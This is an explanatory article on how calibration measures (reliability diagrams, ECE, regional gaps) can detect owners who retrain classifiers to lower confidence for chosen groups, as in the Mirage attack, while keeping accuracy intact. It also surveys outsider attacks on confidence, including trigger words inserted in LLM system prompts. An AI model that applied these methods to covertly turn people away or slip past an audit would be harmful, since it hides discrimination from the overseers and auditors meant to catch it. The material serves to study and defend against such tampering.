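# Detecting tampering with a model's confidence: reliability diagrams, expected calibration error and reference data

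## Confidence, abstention and calibration

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort loan applications into "will repay" and "will default", or photographs of birds by species. Most modern classifiers attach a probability to the class they choose, and many organisations use that probability to decide whether the program should answer. If the probability is low, the program withholds its prediction and a person takes over the case.

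Abstention is meant to catch mistakes before they do harm, but it also lets a model's owner turn people away without refusing them. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed that an owner can retrain a model to lower its probabilities for chosen inputs while keeping its predictions on those inputs about as accurate as before. They also proposed a check in which an auditor compares the model's probabilities with its success rate on a reference dataset, a set of examples with known correct answers. The check uses a few quantities that weather forecasters, statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed for other purposes.

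### Confidence and abstention

A neural network that chooses among $K$ classes first computes $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax outputs are all positive and add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, a lender's two-class model might give an application a logit of 1.4 for repayment and 0 for default. Since $e^{1.4}$ is about 4.06 and $e^{0}$ is 1, the probability of repayment is 4.06/5.06, or 0.80, so the model predicts repayment with confidence 0.80. With $K$ classes, confidence cannot fall below $1/K$, which is 0.5 for two classes.

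Softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, but it does not guarantee that predictions made at 0.80 come true 80% of the time. It is also easy to change the confidence without changing the prediction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied temperature scaling, which does this by dividing every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits in the loan example become 0.7 and 0, and confidence drops from 0.80 to 0.67. The order of the logits does not change, so the model still predicts repayment, and its accuracy over any set of applications is unchanged. As $T$ grows, confidence falls towards $1/K$. Engineers use temperature scaling to correct confidence that is too high, but someone tampering with a model could use the same method to make its confidence less reliable.

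Abstention means declining to give a prediction because confidence is below a set threshold. If the lender sets the threshold at 0.75, the application at 0.80 gets an automatic decision. At 0.67, the same application would go to manual review, although the model would still predict repayment. The share of applications above the threshold is the model's answer rate, and raising the threshold never increases it. Rabanser and colleagues use this threshold rule in their experiments. Other systems abstain based on different signals, such as the entropy of the class probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) or the distance between the network's internal representations of an input and of known examples.

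A model has good reason to abstain when an input is ambiguous, rare or unlike anything in its training data, because a person may then do better. But *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) points out that a model with needlessly low confidence refers many correct predictions to human experts, which adds to their work because they must verify each one. Abstention may also harm applicants. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical dishonest lender that labels certain applicants "uncertain" and deters them with convoluted reviews or demanding requirements, without explicitly denying them. An honest referral and a dishonest one look the same from outside, because in both the confidence was below the threshold. To tell them apart, an auditor needs some standard for what the confidence should have been.

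### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Calibration is that standard. A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A model is underconfident where its confidence is lower than its accuracy and overconfident where its confidence is higher. Both words describe groups of predictions. One borrower either repays or defaults, and neither outcome proves that 0.80 was the wrong number for that borrower.

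A model can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who predicts a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Confidence varies continuously, so few predictions share exactly the same value, and an auditor cannot just count successes at 0.8. Auditors usually group predictions into bins, say from 0.7 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 0.9, and compute the accuracy and mean confidence in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above it indicate underconfidence, because accuracy exceeds confidence, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

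Guo and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for two networks that classify small photographs into 100 categories. The bars for a 5-layer network of a 1998 design lay close to the diagonal. A 110-layer network of a 2016 design was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues also note that the diagrams do not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a bin with five predictions looks as well supported as one with five thousand. Meteorologists therefore add a second plot. Wilks explains in *An Extension of the Reliability Diagram for 3-Category Probability Forecasts* that the full diagram includes how often the forecaster used each probability.

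These tools are older than neural networks of that size. Diemer (1965), in *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting*, a technical note of the US Weather Bureau, reproduced curves for forecasts that instructors at MIT made in 1955–56 and for rain forecasts issued at Salt Lake City between 1960 and 1964. Diemer explained that if a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on 100 occasions, rain should follow on 40 of them; 30 means over-forecasting and 50 means under-forecasting. For the reliability diagram, Guo and colleagues cite DeGroot and Fienberg's 1983 work on comparing forecasters and a 2005 machine-learning study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. The usual reference for expected calibration error (ECE), which condenses the diagram into one number, is *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015) by Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, though they had already defined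 it in a preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014). They worked with two-class problems, sorting predictions into ten bins and comparing the average predicted probability of the positive class in each bin with the fraction of cases that turned out positive. Guo and colleagues used the version for many classes, which compares confidence with accuracy, and reported that most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes ECE as the common way to quantify miscalibration, and researchers now report it in fields including clinical coding and cancer screening.

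### Expected calibration error, worked through

Suppose an auditor has $n$ predictions in $M$ bins. Write $B_m$ for the predictions in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ for their number, and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ for their accuracy and average confidence. The bin error is the gap between the last two. ECE is the average of the bin errors, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

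$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The maximum calibration error is the largest error in any bin. It does not weight bins by their number of predictions, so one badly wrong bin can set its value even if that bin contains very few.

A small example is enough to see how the two behave. A lender's model makes 1,000 predictions that fall into three bins:

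| Average confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Bin error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 0.95 | 0 |

Every bin error is 0, so ECE and the maximum calibration error are also 0. The model still makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 predictions, most of them in the two lower bins. It is calibrated because it makes mistakes at the rate its confidence implies.

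Now let the model get only 540 of the 600 predictions in the top bin right, and leave the other bins alone. Accuracy in that bin falls to 540/600, or 0.90, against a confidence of 0.95. The bin error is 0.05, the bin holds 60% of the predictions, and the other two bins contribute nothing:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$$

On real data even a calibrated model would rarely score exactly 0, since chance and the choice of bins both affect the result.

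ECE also measures something different from accuracy. Naeini and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on simulated data. It got 99% of cases right but had an ECE of 0.14. An auditor who checked only its accuracy would have missed the calibration error.

### The direction of the error

A second change to the original three bins raises the number of correct predictions in the middle bin from 225 to 255 out of 300. Accuracy in that bin rises to 0.85 while confidence stays at 0.75, so the bin error is 0.10 and ECE is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. The first change produced the same ECE, even though it made the model overconfident and this one makes it underconfident.

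The vertical bars in the ECE formula take the absolute value of each bin's gap, so ECE measures the average size of the error but not its direction. Without the bars, an overconfident bin and an underconfident bin could cancel and leave a badly calibrated model with a score of 0. An auditor who suspects that somebody has lowered a model's confidence needs to know the direction of the error as well as its size.

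Ao and colleagues make this complaint about ECE and propose a signed version, the Miscalibration Score (MCS), which drops the absolute value and subtracts accuracy from confidence:

$$\text{MCS} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

A positive score means overconfidence overall and a negative score underconfidence. The score equals the model's average confidence minus its accuracy over the whole dataset, however the predictions are binned. This is because multiplying a bin's average confidence by its number of predictions gives the sum of its confidences, and multiplying its accuracy by the same number gives its count of correct predictions. The next table shows both measures for the example, and its last row makes the two changes at once.

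| Version of the model | Right, of 1,000 | ECE | Largest bin error | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top bin overconfident | 820 | 0.03 | 0.05 | +0.03 |
| Middle bin underconfident | 880 | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Both changes | 850 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last row shows why a signed score cannot replace ECE. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.85, so the signed score is 0 even though two of the three bins are miscalibrated. An auditor does better using both measures together, or using the reliability diagram, which shows the direction of each bin's error.

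The sign also matters with real models. Ao and colleagues measured the ECE of two image classifiers. It was 8.7% for a Swin Transformer tested on ImageNet and 9.3% for a ResNet-34 tested on the smaller Tiny-ImageNet. Although these values are similar, a class-weighted form of the signed score was negative for the Swin Transformer and positive for the ResNet-34. Several of the newer transformer models in their comparison were underconfident before any adjustment, whereas Guo and colleagues had found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident.

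### The regional gap

All the measures so far group predictions by confidence or pool them completely. An auditor may instead want to know how the model treats one kind of input, such as applications from self-employed people. The regional gap answers that. For a region $R$, meaning any defined set of inputs, it is the accuracy minus the average confidence over the $n_R$ examples that belong to it, whatever bins they fall in:

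$$\text{gap}(R) = \frac{1}{n_R} \sum_{i \in R} (c_i - \hat{p}_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\hat{p}_i$ is its confidence. Suppose the reference dataset contains 50 self-employed applicants. The model is right about 45 of them, an accuracy of 0.90, and its average confidence on them is 0.70, so the regional gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20. The calculation doesn't depend on which confidence bins the 50 fall into. Some may be in the bin around 0.55 and others in the bin around 0.75, alongside other kinds of applicants.

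A positive regional gap means underconfidence, the opposite of a positive Miscalibration Score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) subtract in the same order in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, where they define a "miscalibration field" as the expected outcome minus the confidence at each point of the input space. They developed the field because inputs with the same confidence can have errors in opposite directions, which is a problem for any measure that sorts inputs by confidence alone.

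A single prediction reveals little about how calibration varies across inputs. At a confidence of 0.70, a correct prediction contributes +0.30 to the gap between accuracy and confidence, and a wrong one contributes −0.70. Even a perfectly calibrated model produces both, so only the average over many examples is informative. To compute the gap for a region, the auditor therefore has to decide which inputs belong to it and have enough of them, correctly labeled, in the reference dataset.

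## What tampering with confidence in one region looks like

In the threat that Rabanser and colleagues describe, a model's owner lowers its confidence on certain people without changing its predictions, so that the confidence falls below the abstention threshold and those people are turned away. The inputs the owner picks form the tampered region. An auditor doesn't know which inputs those are and has to work out which region to examine.

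The owner can define the region by a rule or by examples. Rabanser and colleagues used a rule on a set of loan records, selecting applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Photographs have no columns to filter on, so for those they used examples. They took a model that sorts images into 20 broad categories and lowered its confidence on images of willows, one of five kinds of tree in its "trees" category.

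A dishonest lender who does this instead of rejecting people openly shows regulators fewer outright rejections, which lowers the risk of a discrimination charge. The lender also keeps a working model and can still read the prediction behind each abstention.

### Why a check of accuracy does not notice

Accuracy depends on which class has the largest probability, not on how large that probability is. Suppose a lender's model classifies all 1,000 applicants in a test file, with none sent to manual review, and gets 850 right. Fifty of the applicants are self-employed, and the model is right about 45 of them, with an average confidence of 0.90. The lender then lowers the model's confidence on these 50 to 0.60, which is below the 0.75 threshold, so all of them go to manual review. The model's predictions don't change, so its accuracy is still 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the self-employed. Even an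 auditor who scores only the other 950 cases would find 805 right, which also rounds to 0.85.

Comparing accuracy group by group does not reveal the tampering either. In the loan experiment, accuracy inside the tampered region was 93.6% before the tampering and 93.7% after. Across the five datasets that Rabanser and colleagues used for their main results, overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points and accuracy inside the region by less than 0.2.

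An auditor who compared answer rates instead would find that the self-employed get automatic decisions less often. But the owner could reply that self-employed people's cases are harder to predict, and the auditor could not refute that from answer rates alone.

### A network that differs only inside the region

Temperature scaling would be poorly suited to this purpose, because it lowers confidence for everybody and hardly changes the order in which people fall below the threshold. Rabanser (2025) measured its effect on a small image classifier in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.142 to 0.008, but the average gap between the model's accuracy at each answer rate and the accuracy a perfect ordering would allow fell only from 0.086 to 0.085. An owner who wants to turn away one group needs a change that moves that group down the order and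 leaves everyone else in place.

Rabanser and colleagues prove that such a change is always possible. Their lemma concerns feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. The owner picks some of the input features and sets a range for each, for example an age between 18 and 35 and a credit score between 300 and 600. Together the ranges define a box $S$ in the space of inputs. For any such network $f$ and any such box, there is an altered network $f'$ with

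$$f'(x) = f(x) \ \text{ outside } S, \qquad f'(x) = f(x) + c \ \text{ inside } S,$$

where the outputs are logits and $c$ is a list of fixed amounts, one per class, none of them negative. The owner chooses the amounts. The proof works by adding neurons that stay at zero unless every chosen feature lies within its range, and that otherwise pass a signal on to the output.

The loan application from the previous section has a logit of 1.4 for repayment and 0 for default, so the model's confidence is 0.80. If the application falls inside the box and the owner adds 1 to the logit for default, the logits become 1.4 and 1. The model still predicts repayment, but its confidence drops to 0.60. The ban on negative amounts does not prevent this drop, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 1 to the logit for default has the same effect as subtracting 1 from the logit for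 repayment.

The lemma does not guarantee that predictions inside the box stay the same. A second applicant in the same box might have logits of 0.8 and 0. After the shift they are 0.8 and 1, and the prediction flips to default. A fixed shift preserves the prediction only when the leading class was far enough ahead. Rabanser and colleagues have therefore proved that an owner can change confidence in a chosen region without any effect elsewhere.

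Cryptographers can prove that a given output came from a given hidden model, but this wouldn't detect the tampering, because the altered network is also a valid model and would pass the same test. A proof that covered the training process could offer more protection, though Rabanser and colleagues consider the existing methods feasible only for simple models.

### Mirage and the confidence it aims for

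Building the extra neurons by hand is cumbersome, and finer control over confidence requires more of them. Mirage, the practical attack that Rabanser and colleagues developed, changes the model through further training instead. Outside the region the model keeps learning to predict as usual. Inside it, the training pulls the model's probabilities towards a target distribution. With $C$ classes and true class $y$, the target is

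$$t(y) = \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}, \qquad t(\ell) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} \ \text{ for every other class } \ell.$$

The target assigns $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) of the probability to the true class, then divides the rest equally among all the classes, including the true one. The true class's probability is therefore $\varepsilon$ higher than that of any other class. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the true class gets all the probability, and if it is 0, every class gets the same.

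The first formula gives the confidence an auditor can expect in a tampered region. For 20 classes and an epsilon of 0.15, it is 0.15 + 0.85/20, or about 0.19. For two classes and an epsilon of 0.20, it is 0.20 + 0.80/2, or 0.60. The next table lists the expected confidence for all five datasets, the accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues measured inside each region after the tampering, and the regional gap that follows if the model hits its target exactly.

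| Data and tampered region | Classes | Epsilon | Expected confidence | Accuracy in region | Implied regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, a rectangle within one class | 3 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 1.00 | +0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, willows | 20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.92 | +0.73 |
| UTKFace portraits sorted by age, white men | 12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.62 | +0.40 |
| Credit records, young applicants with low scores | 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.94 | +0.34 |
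| Adult income records, married people in professional jobs | 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | +0.21 |

In the Credit region, for example, the model is correct for 94% of the applicants, but Mirage's target confidence is only 0.60. A calibration check tests for this mismatch.

The model's actual confidences scatter around the target. At one point Rabanser and colleagues put the centre of the scatter at $1/C + \varepsilon$, which is a reasonable approximation for many classes but a poor one for two. It gives 0.70 for the Credit data, whereas the target distribution gives 0.60, so an auditor who relied on the approximation could check the wrong bin.

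The owner also has to choose epsilon with the threshold in mind. If the model abstains below a confidence of $\tau$, the target falls under the threshold only when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{C\tau - 1}{C - 1}.$$

For two classes and a threshold of 0.75, epsilon must be below 0.5, and the owner will want it well below that because of the scatter. A high epsilon also makes it hard to single out the chosen people, because confidences inside and outside the region overlap more. On the UTKFace portraits, the overlap was 0.11 at an epsilon of 0.15 and 0.91 at 0.80.

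Setting epsilon to zero undermines the attack, because nothing in the target then favours the true class. On the Credit data, accuracy inside the region fell from 93.6% to 51.3%, close to chance. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an accuracy audit would easily catch this. That seems right if the auditor scores the region separately, but the region is so small that overall accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Calibration would be little help here, because a model with a confidence of about 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.51 is almost perfectly calibrated. A small positive epsilon hides Mirage from an accuracy check, but it also creates the gap between accuracy and confidence that a calibration check measures.

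### Outsiders who change the input

Earlier research had shown that a model's confidence can change a lot while the predicted class stays the same. In most of that work, the attacker is an outsider who cannot change the model and instead alters its inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, added tiny perturbations to photographs, which lowered confidence in correct predictions and raised it in wrong ones. In one of their examples, a network labelled a pair of binoculars as a tank with higher confidence than it labelled a real tank. They also describe a hypothetical attack on a lender, with the roles reversed from Mirage. An outsider tries to bankrupt the company by getting it to lend to people who will default. The company monitors its model's accuracy, which does not drop, so it does not detect the attack. One practical obstacle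 is that the attacker must know the correct answer for each input.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) attacked a ResNet-50 image classifier with 88% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Their underconfidence attack cut its average confidence from 0.916 to 0.465 and raised its ECE from 0.052 to 0.540, without changing any predicted labels. The attacker needed only the model's outputs and typically about 43 queries per image. Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For images that started near 90%, a ten-point drop took 8.5 queries on average and a ten-point rise took 36.5. Some tools for spotting manipulated images detected the attack poorly. On a scale where 50 is chance, one tool scored 90.1 against an ordinary attack but 54.2 against this one, though another still scored 90.2 against this one.

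Graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network such as bank accounts linked by transactions, have a similar weakness. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can add or remove links to one target account. In its example, a fraudster links to both honest and fraudulent users, which lowers the fraud score from 99% to 60%. The model still labels the account fraudulent, but the score is now too low for automatic action, so a person has to review it.

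They also calculated the limit of such an attack. If it lowers every confidence to $1/C$ and keeps every label, ECE equals accuracy minus $1/C$. The same formula gives the largest gap a model's owner can create in a region without changing predictions. This is 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87 for the willows and 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44 for the Credit region. The largest gap an auditor could find is therefore smaller in a two-class model.

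Language models can also state their confidence in words, such as by adding "80%" to an answer. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the average stated confidence by up to 30% by swapping synonyms, adding typos or appending strings of trigger words. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, both now old models. The answers often changed along with the confidence, so this attack is easier to notice than the others, and an accuracy check might well reveal it.

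For an auditor, the main question is whether any of this would show up on reference data that nobody has altered.

| Attack | Who acts | What they alter | Prediction kept? | Visible on untouched reference data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage (Rabanser and colleagues) | The model's owner | The model | Almost always | Yes, if the data include the region |
| Galil and El-Yaniv | An outsider | Single images | Yes | No |
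| Obadinma and colleagues | An outsider | Single images | Yes | No |
| Dang and colleagues | An outsider | Links to one point in a graph | Yes | No, if the auditor uses the original graph |
| Obadinma and Zhu | An outsider | Questions or standing instructions | Often not | Only if the altered instructions stay in place |

An attack on individual inputs doesn't change the model, so an auditor who ran clean test images through the ResNet-50 during such an attack would still measure an ECE of 0.052. To find the attack, the auditor would need the altered inputs. Mirage changes the model itself, so an auditor who submits an unaltered example from the tampered region gets the same lowered confidence as a real applicant would.

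The attack on language models can be of either kind. Changing the wording of one user's question affects only that question. But Obadinma and Zhu also placed their trigger words in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each user's question. They point out that an intruder who did this to a live service would also distort the stated confidence on later, harmless questions. These would include an auditor's reference questions if the auditor sent them through the same service, but not if the auditor tested a clean copy of the model.

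## The case for calibration checks as a detector

A lender may say that self-employed applicants are harder to predict. An auditor can test this claim with labelled examples, but not with answer rates alone. If the cases are hard, the model gets many of them wrong, and its accuracy is about 0.60 when its confidence is 0.60. If the lender has tampered with the model, its accuracy is still 0.90 when its confidence is 0.60. Rabanser and colleagues based their check, Confidential Guardian, on this difference.

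### Why the gap has to appear

Mirage leaves accuracy in the region almost unchanged, so any drop in average confidence widens the regional gap by the same amount:

$$\text{gap after} = \text{gap before} + \text{drop in average confidence}$$

If the model was calibrated on the region before tampering, the gap between accuracy and confidence starts at 0, and the whole drop in confidence becomes underconfidence. For the self-employed applicants, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.60 produces a gap of +0.30.

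The owner cannot make this drop as small as they like. To turn away everyone in the region, the owner has to bring every confidence below the abstention threshold $\tau$, which puts the average below $\tau$ too. It follows that

$$\text{gap}(R) > \text{acc}(R) - \tau.$$

With an accuracy of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.75, the gap between accuracy and confidence must exceed 0.15. This holds whether the owner lowers confidence with Mirage or with another method.

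The inequality is weaker where the model is less accurate. In the tampered region of the Adult income records, accuracy is about 0.76, so a threshold of 0.75 forces a gap of only 0.01. Abstaining at that threshold is almost justified, and the owner needs to lower the model's confidence only a little. The check therefore works best in the most blatant cases, where the owner turns away people whom the model predicts very well.

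Obadinma and colleagues' attacks on single images raised ECE more than tenfold in many cases, which also suggests that calibration checks can detect tampering. But an auditor of a tampered model has to find a small affected region among many untouched inputs.

### A point far above the diagonal

A reliability diagram groups predictions by confidence, not by kind of input, so it may not show a gap in one region. Mirage's gap does show up because the training pulls every confidence in the region towards the same target. The tampered predictions collect in one low-confidence bin, with some in neighbouring bins. Most of them are right, whereas the honest predictions in that bin are often wrong. The tampered predictions therefore raise the bin's accuracy above its confidence, which moves its point above the diagonal.

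In the first section, the lender's model made 1,000 predictions and was perfectly calibrated, with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.55, 300 at 0.75 and 600 at 0.95. Suppose the lender picks 40 applicants from the top bin, 38 of whom the model predicts correctly, and lowers the model's confidence in those 40 predictions to 0.55.

| Average confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Bin error |
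|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 140 | 93 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 560 | 532 | 0.95 | 0 |

The model still gets 850 predictions right. The top bin shows no trace of the 40 applicants who left it, because those who remain are right 95% of the time. Only the bottom bin has changed. Its error is the regional gap multiplied by the tampered share of the bin:

$$\frac{40}{140} \times (0.95 - 0.55) \approx 0.11$$

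If the bin had held 10 untampered predictions instead of 100, the tampered share would have been 40/50 and the bin error 0.32. Tampering is therefore easiest to detect at a confidence that the untampered model rarely produces. A good classifier with 20 classes seldom has a confidence as low as 0.19, so tampered images make up most of that bin. A two-class model's confidence cannot fall below 0.50, and its lowest bins mix tampered images with untampered borderline cases.

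An auditor may not know where to look for the raised point, because the owner chooses the target confidence. Rabanser and colleagues describe a variant of Mirage that spreads the leftover probability over a few plausible classes instead of all of them. With an epsilon of 0.15 and two plausible classes, the target confidence is 0.15 + 0.85/2, or about 0.58. This variant would put the tampered willows in the middle of the diagram instead of near its left edge.

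The regional gap follows from the owner's aim, but the lowered confidences gather in one bin because Mirage uses a single target. An owner who spread them over several bins would produce the same regional gap but a less conspicuous diagram.

### The decision rule

The auditor runs the model on the reference dataset, sorts the predictions into bins of equal width and raises an alarm if any bin error exceeds alpha, the largest calibration error the auditor is willing to tolerate:

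$$\text{alarm if } \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| > \alpha \ \text{ for any bin } m$$

Rabanser and colleagues run this rule inside a cryptographic protocol that keeps the model secret, and they avoid division. For each bin, the algorithm records the number of predictions $N_m$, the number of correct ones $A_m$ and the sum of the confidences $C_m$, then tests whether $|A_m - C_m|$ is greater than $\alpha N_m$. In the bottom bin of the lender's table, 93 predictions are correct and the confidences add up to $140 \times 0.55 = 77$, a difference of 16. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is $0.05 \times 140 = 7$, so the auditor raises an alarm.

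The published algorithm's heading does not quite match its steps. The heading lists a "tolerated ECE threshold" as an input and gives an ECE below it as the result, but the steps compare each bin's error with alpha and never compute ECE. Passing every bin still ensures an ECE below the threshold, except in an exact tie, because ECE is a weighted average of the bin errors and cannot exceed the largest one. But a low ECE can hide a large error in one bin. The lender's tampered model has an ECE of 0.14 × 0.114, or 0.016, well under 0.05, so an auditor who tested ECE instead would let it through. The per-bin rule is stricter and suits the purpose better because Mirage concentrates its effect in one bin.

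A comment beside the main step appears to misdescribe the test. It describes a limit on the average of the individual errors, with the absolute value taken for each prediction before averaging, which is different from the bin error. For example, if 80 of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.80 are right, the bin error is 0. But the 80 correct predictions are each off by 0.20 and the 20 wrong ones by 0.80, so the average individual error is 0.32. An auditor who programmed the comment instead of the step would flag perfectly calibrated models.

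The rule has a practical advantage over the regional gap because the auditor doesn't need to name a suspect region. The reference dataset only needs to include people from the tampered region, since their predictions will fall into some bin and the rule checks every bin. For the same reason, the auditor doesn't need to know the owner's epsilon.

Like ECE, the rule ignores the direction of the error, so overconfident and underconfident bins trigger the same alarm. It also sets no minimum number of predictions per bin, so a bin containing only one correct prediction at 0.55 has an error of 0.45 and triggers an alarm. An empty bin always passes because both sides of the comparison are 0.

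### Experiments on five datasets

On each of five datasets, Rabanser and colleagues first trained an ordinary model on all the data and calibrated it with temperature scaling. They then trained it further with Mirage to lower its confidence in one region, and measured its accuracy and calibration on data that included that region.

| Data | What the model predicts | Model | Tampered region | Reference examples | In the region, about |
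|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Which of 3 clusters a point belongs to | Network with one hidden layer | A rectangle inside one cluster | 420 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 | Which of 20 broad categories a photograph shows | ResNet-18 | Willow trees | 10,000 | 100 |
| UTKFace | A person's age, in 12 ten-year groups | ResNet-50 | White men | 4,741 | 1,087 |
| Credit | Whether a borrower repays a loan | Shallow network | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 9,000 | 194 |
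| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Shallow network | Married people in professional jobs | 9,769 | 820 |

The Gaussian mixture is an artificial set of points from three bell-shaped clouds in the plane, two with 1,000 points each and one with 100. This let the researchers see exactly where the region lay and what happened at its edges. The two ResNets are standard image classifiers, 18 and 50 layers deep.

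The main results use the epsilon values given earlier for each dataset. The last column shows the bin error at Mirage's target confidence.

| Data | Region share | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | Bin error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 5.31% | 97.62% | 97.58% | 0.0327 | 0.0910 | 0.3721 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00% | 83.98% | 83.92% | 0.0662 | 0.1821 | 0.5845 |
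| UTKFace | 22.92% | 56.91% | 56.98% | 0.0671 | 0.1728 | 0.3287 |
| Credit | 2.16% | 91.71% | 91.78% | 0.0094 | 0.0292 | 0.1135 |
| Adult | 8.39% | 85.02% | 84.93% | 0.0109 | 0.0234 | 0.0916 |

Accuracy hardly changed on any dataset, while ECE more than doubled on all of them and tripled on Credit. The bin errors were about two to four times the ECE of the same tampered model. On CIFAR-100, Mirage aimed for a confidence of about 0.19. A bin error of 0.58 at that confidence means the model classified about 77% of those images correctly, though it gave itself only about a 19% chance of being right.

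Testing each bin helps most on the two-class data. With an alpha of 0.05, the tampered Credit and Adult models would pass a test of ECE, at 0.029 and 0.023, but fail the test on single bins, at 0.114 and 0.092.

If the honest predictions are calibrated, the share of tampered predictions in each bin is roughly the bin error divided by the regional gap that Mirage's target implies. That share is about 80% for the two image datasets and 66% for the Gaussian mixture, but only 43% for Adult and 34% for Credit. This fits the expectation that tampered predictions in a two-class model share their bin with more honest ones. The low share for Credit also explains why its point is only modestly above the diagonal, even though the model is right about 94% of the people in the region.

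The rise in ECE on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain. Each prediction contributes at most $1/n$ to the total in either direction, so changing one prediction can move ECE by at most $2/n$. Willows make up 1% of the images, so changing only their predictions could raise ECE by at most 0.02, but it rose by 0.116. Even changing the predictions for all the trees, which make up 5% of the images, could raise it by at most 0.10. Most likely, the extra training also altered confidence on many other images. If so, the rise partly reflects a poorly contained attack, and an owner who kept the changes inside the region would raise ECE much less. This is less of a concern for the bin error, because 100 willows in an otherwise nearly empty bin are enough to make it large.

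The table also omits the bin error at the targeted confidence before the tampering. An honest model can have large errors in sparsely filled bins, so without this value an auditor cannot tell how much of the 0.5845 measured after the tampering is due to Mirage. Rabanser and colleagues measured the size of the errors but did not count how often the rule would raise an alarm about an honest model.

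They repeated the attack on eight other regions, two for each of the four real datasets. For CIFAR-100 they chose orchids and mushrooms, and for UTKFace they chose women and Asian people. For Adult they chose people with a bachelor's degree who work in the private sector, and husbands with more than 13 years of education. For Credit they chose loans above $20,000 and loans with an interest rate below 6%. They present these results only as diagrams, without a table of values, and report that the reliability diagrams in all their experiments were clearly abnormal at the targeted confidence and in the adjacent bins. The regions differ enough in size and kind that the result for willows is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of region. All the models were neural networks, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of classifier.

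### Models that predict a number

Some models predict a quantity, such as a house price or a patient's length of stay, instead of a class. Such a model can express uncertainty by giving a mean and a variance for each input, and it can abstain when the variance is too large. Rabanser and colleagues adapted Mirage to these models. Inside the region, the training penalises the model whenever its variance $\sigma^2$ differs from a high target:

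$$\bigl(\log \sigma^2(x) - \log \sigma^2_{\text{target}}\bigr)^2$$

One test of the tampering used artificial data with one input $x$, following a wavy curve with noise that is strongest near $x = 0$. The target region ran from −3 to −2, and the target variance was 4, a standard deviation of 2. The noise formula gives a true standard deviation between about 0.21 and 0.34 in that region, so the target is six to nine times the true value. The plots show that the tampered model's uncertainty band widens inside the region, while the untampered model's band stays normal.

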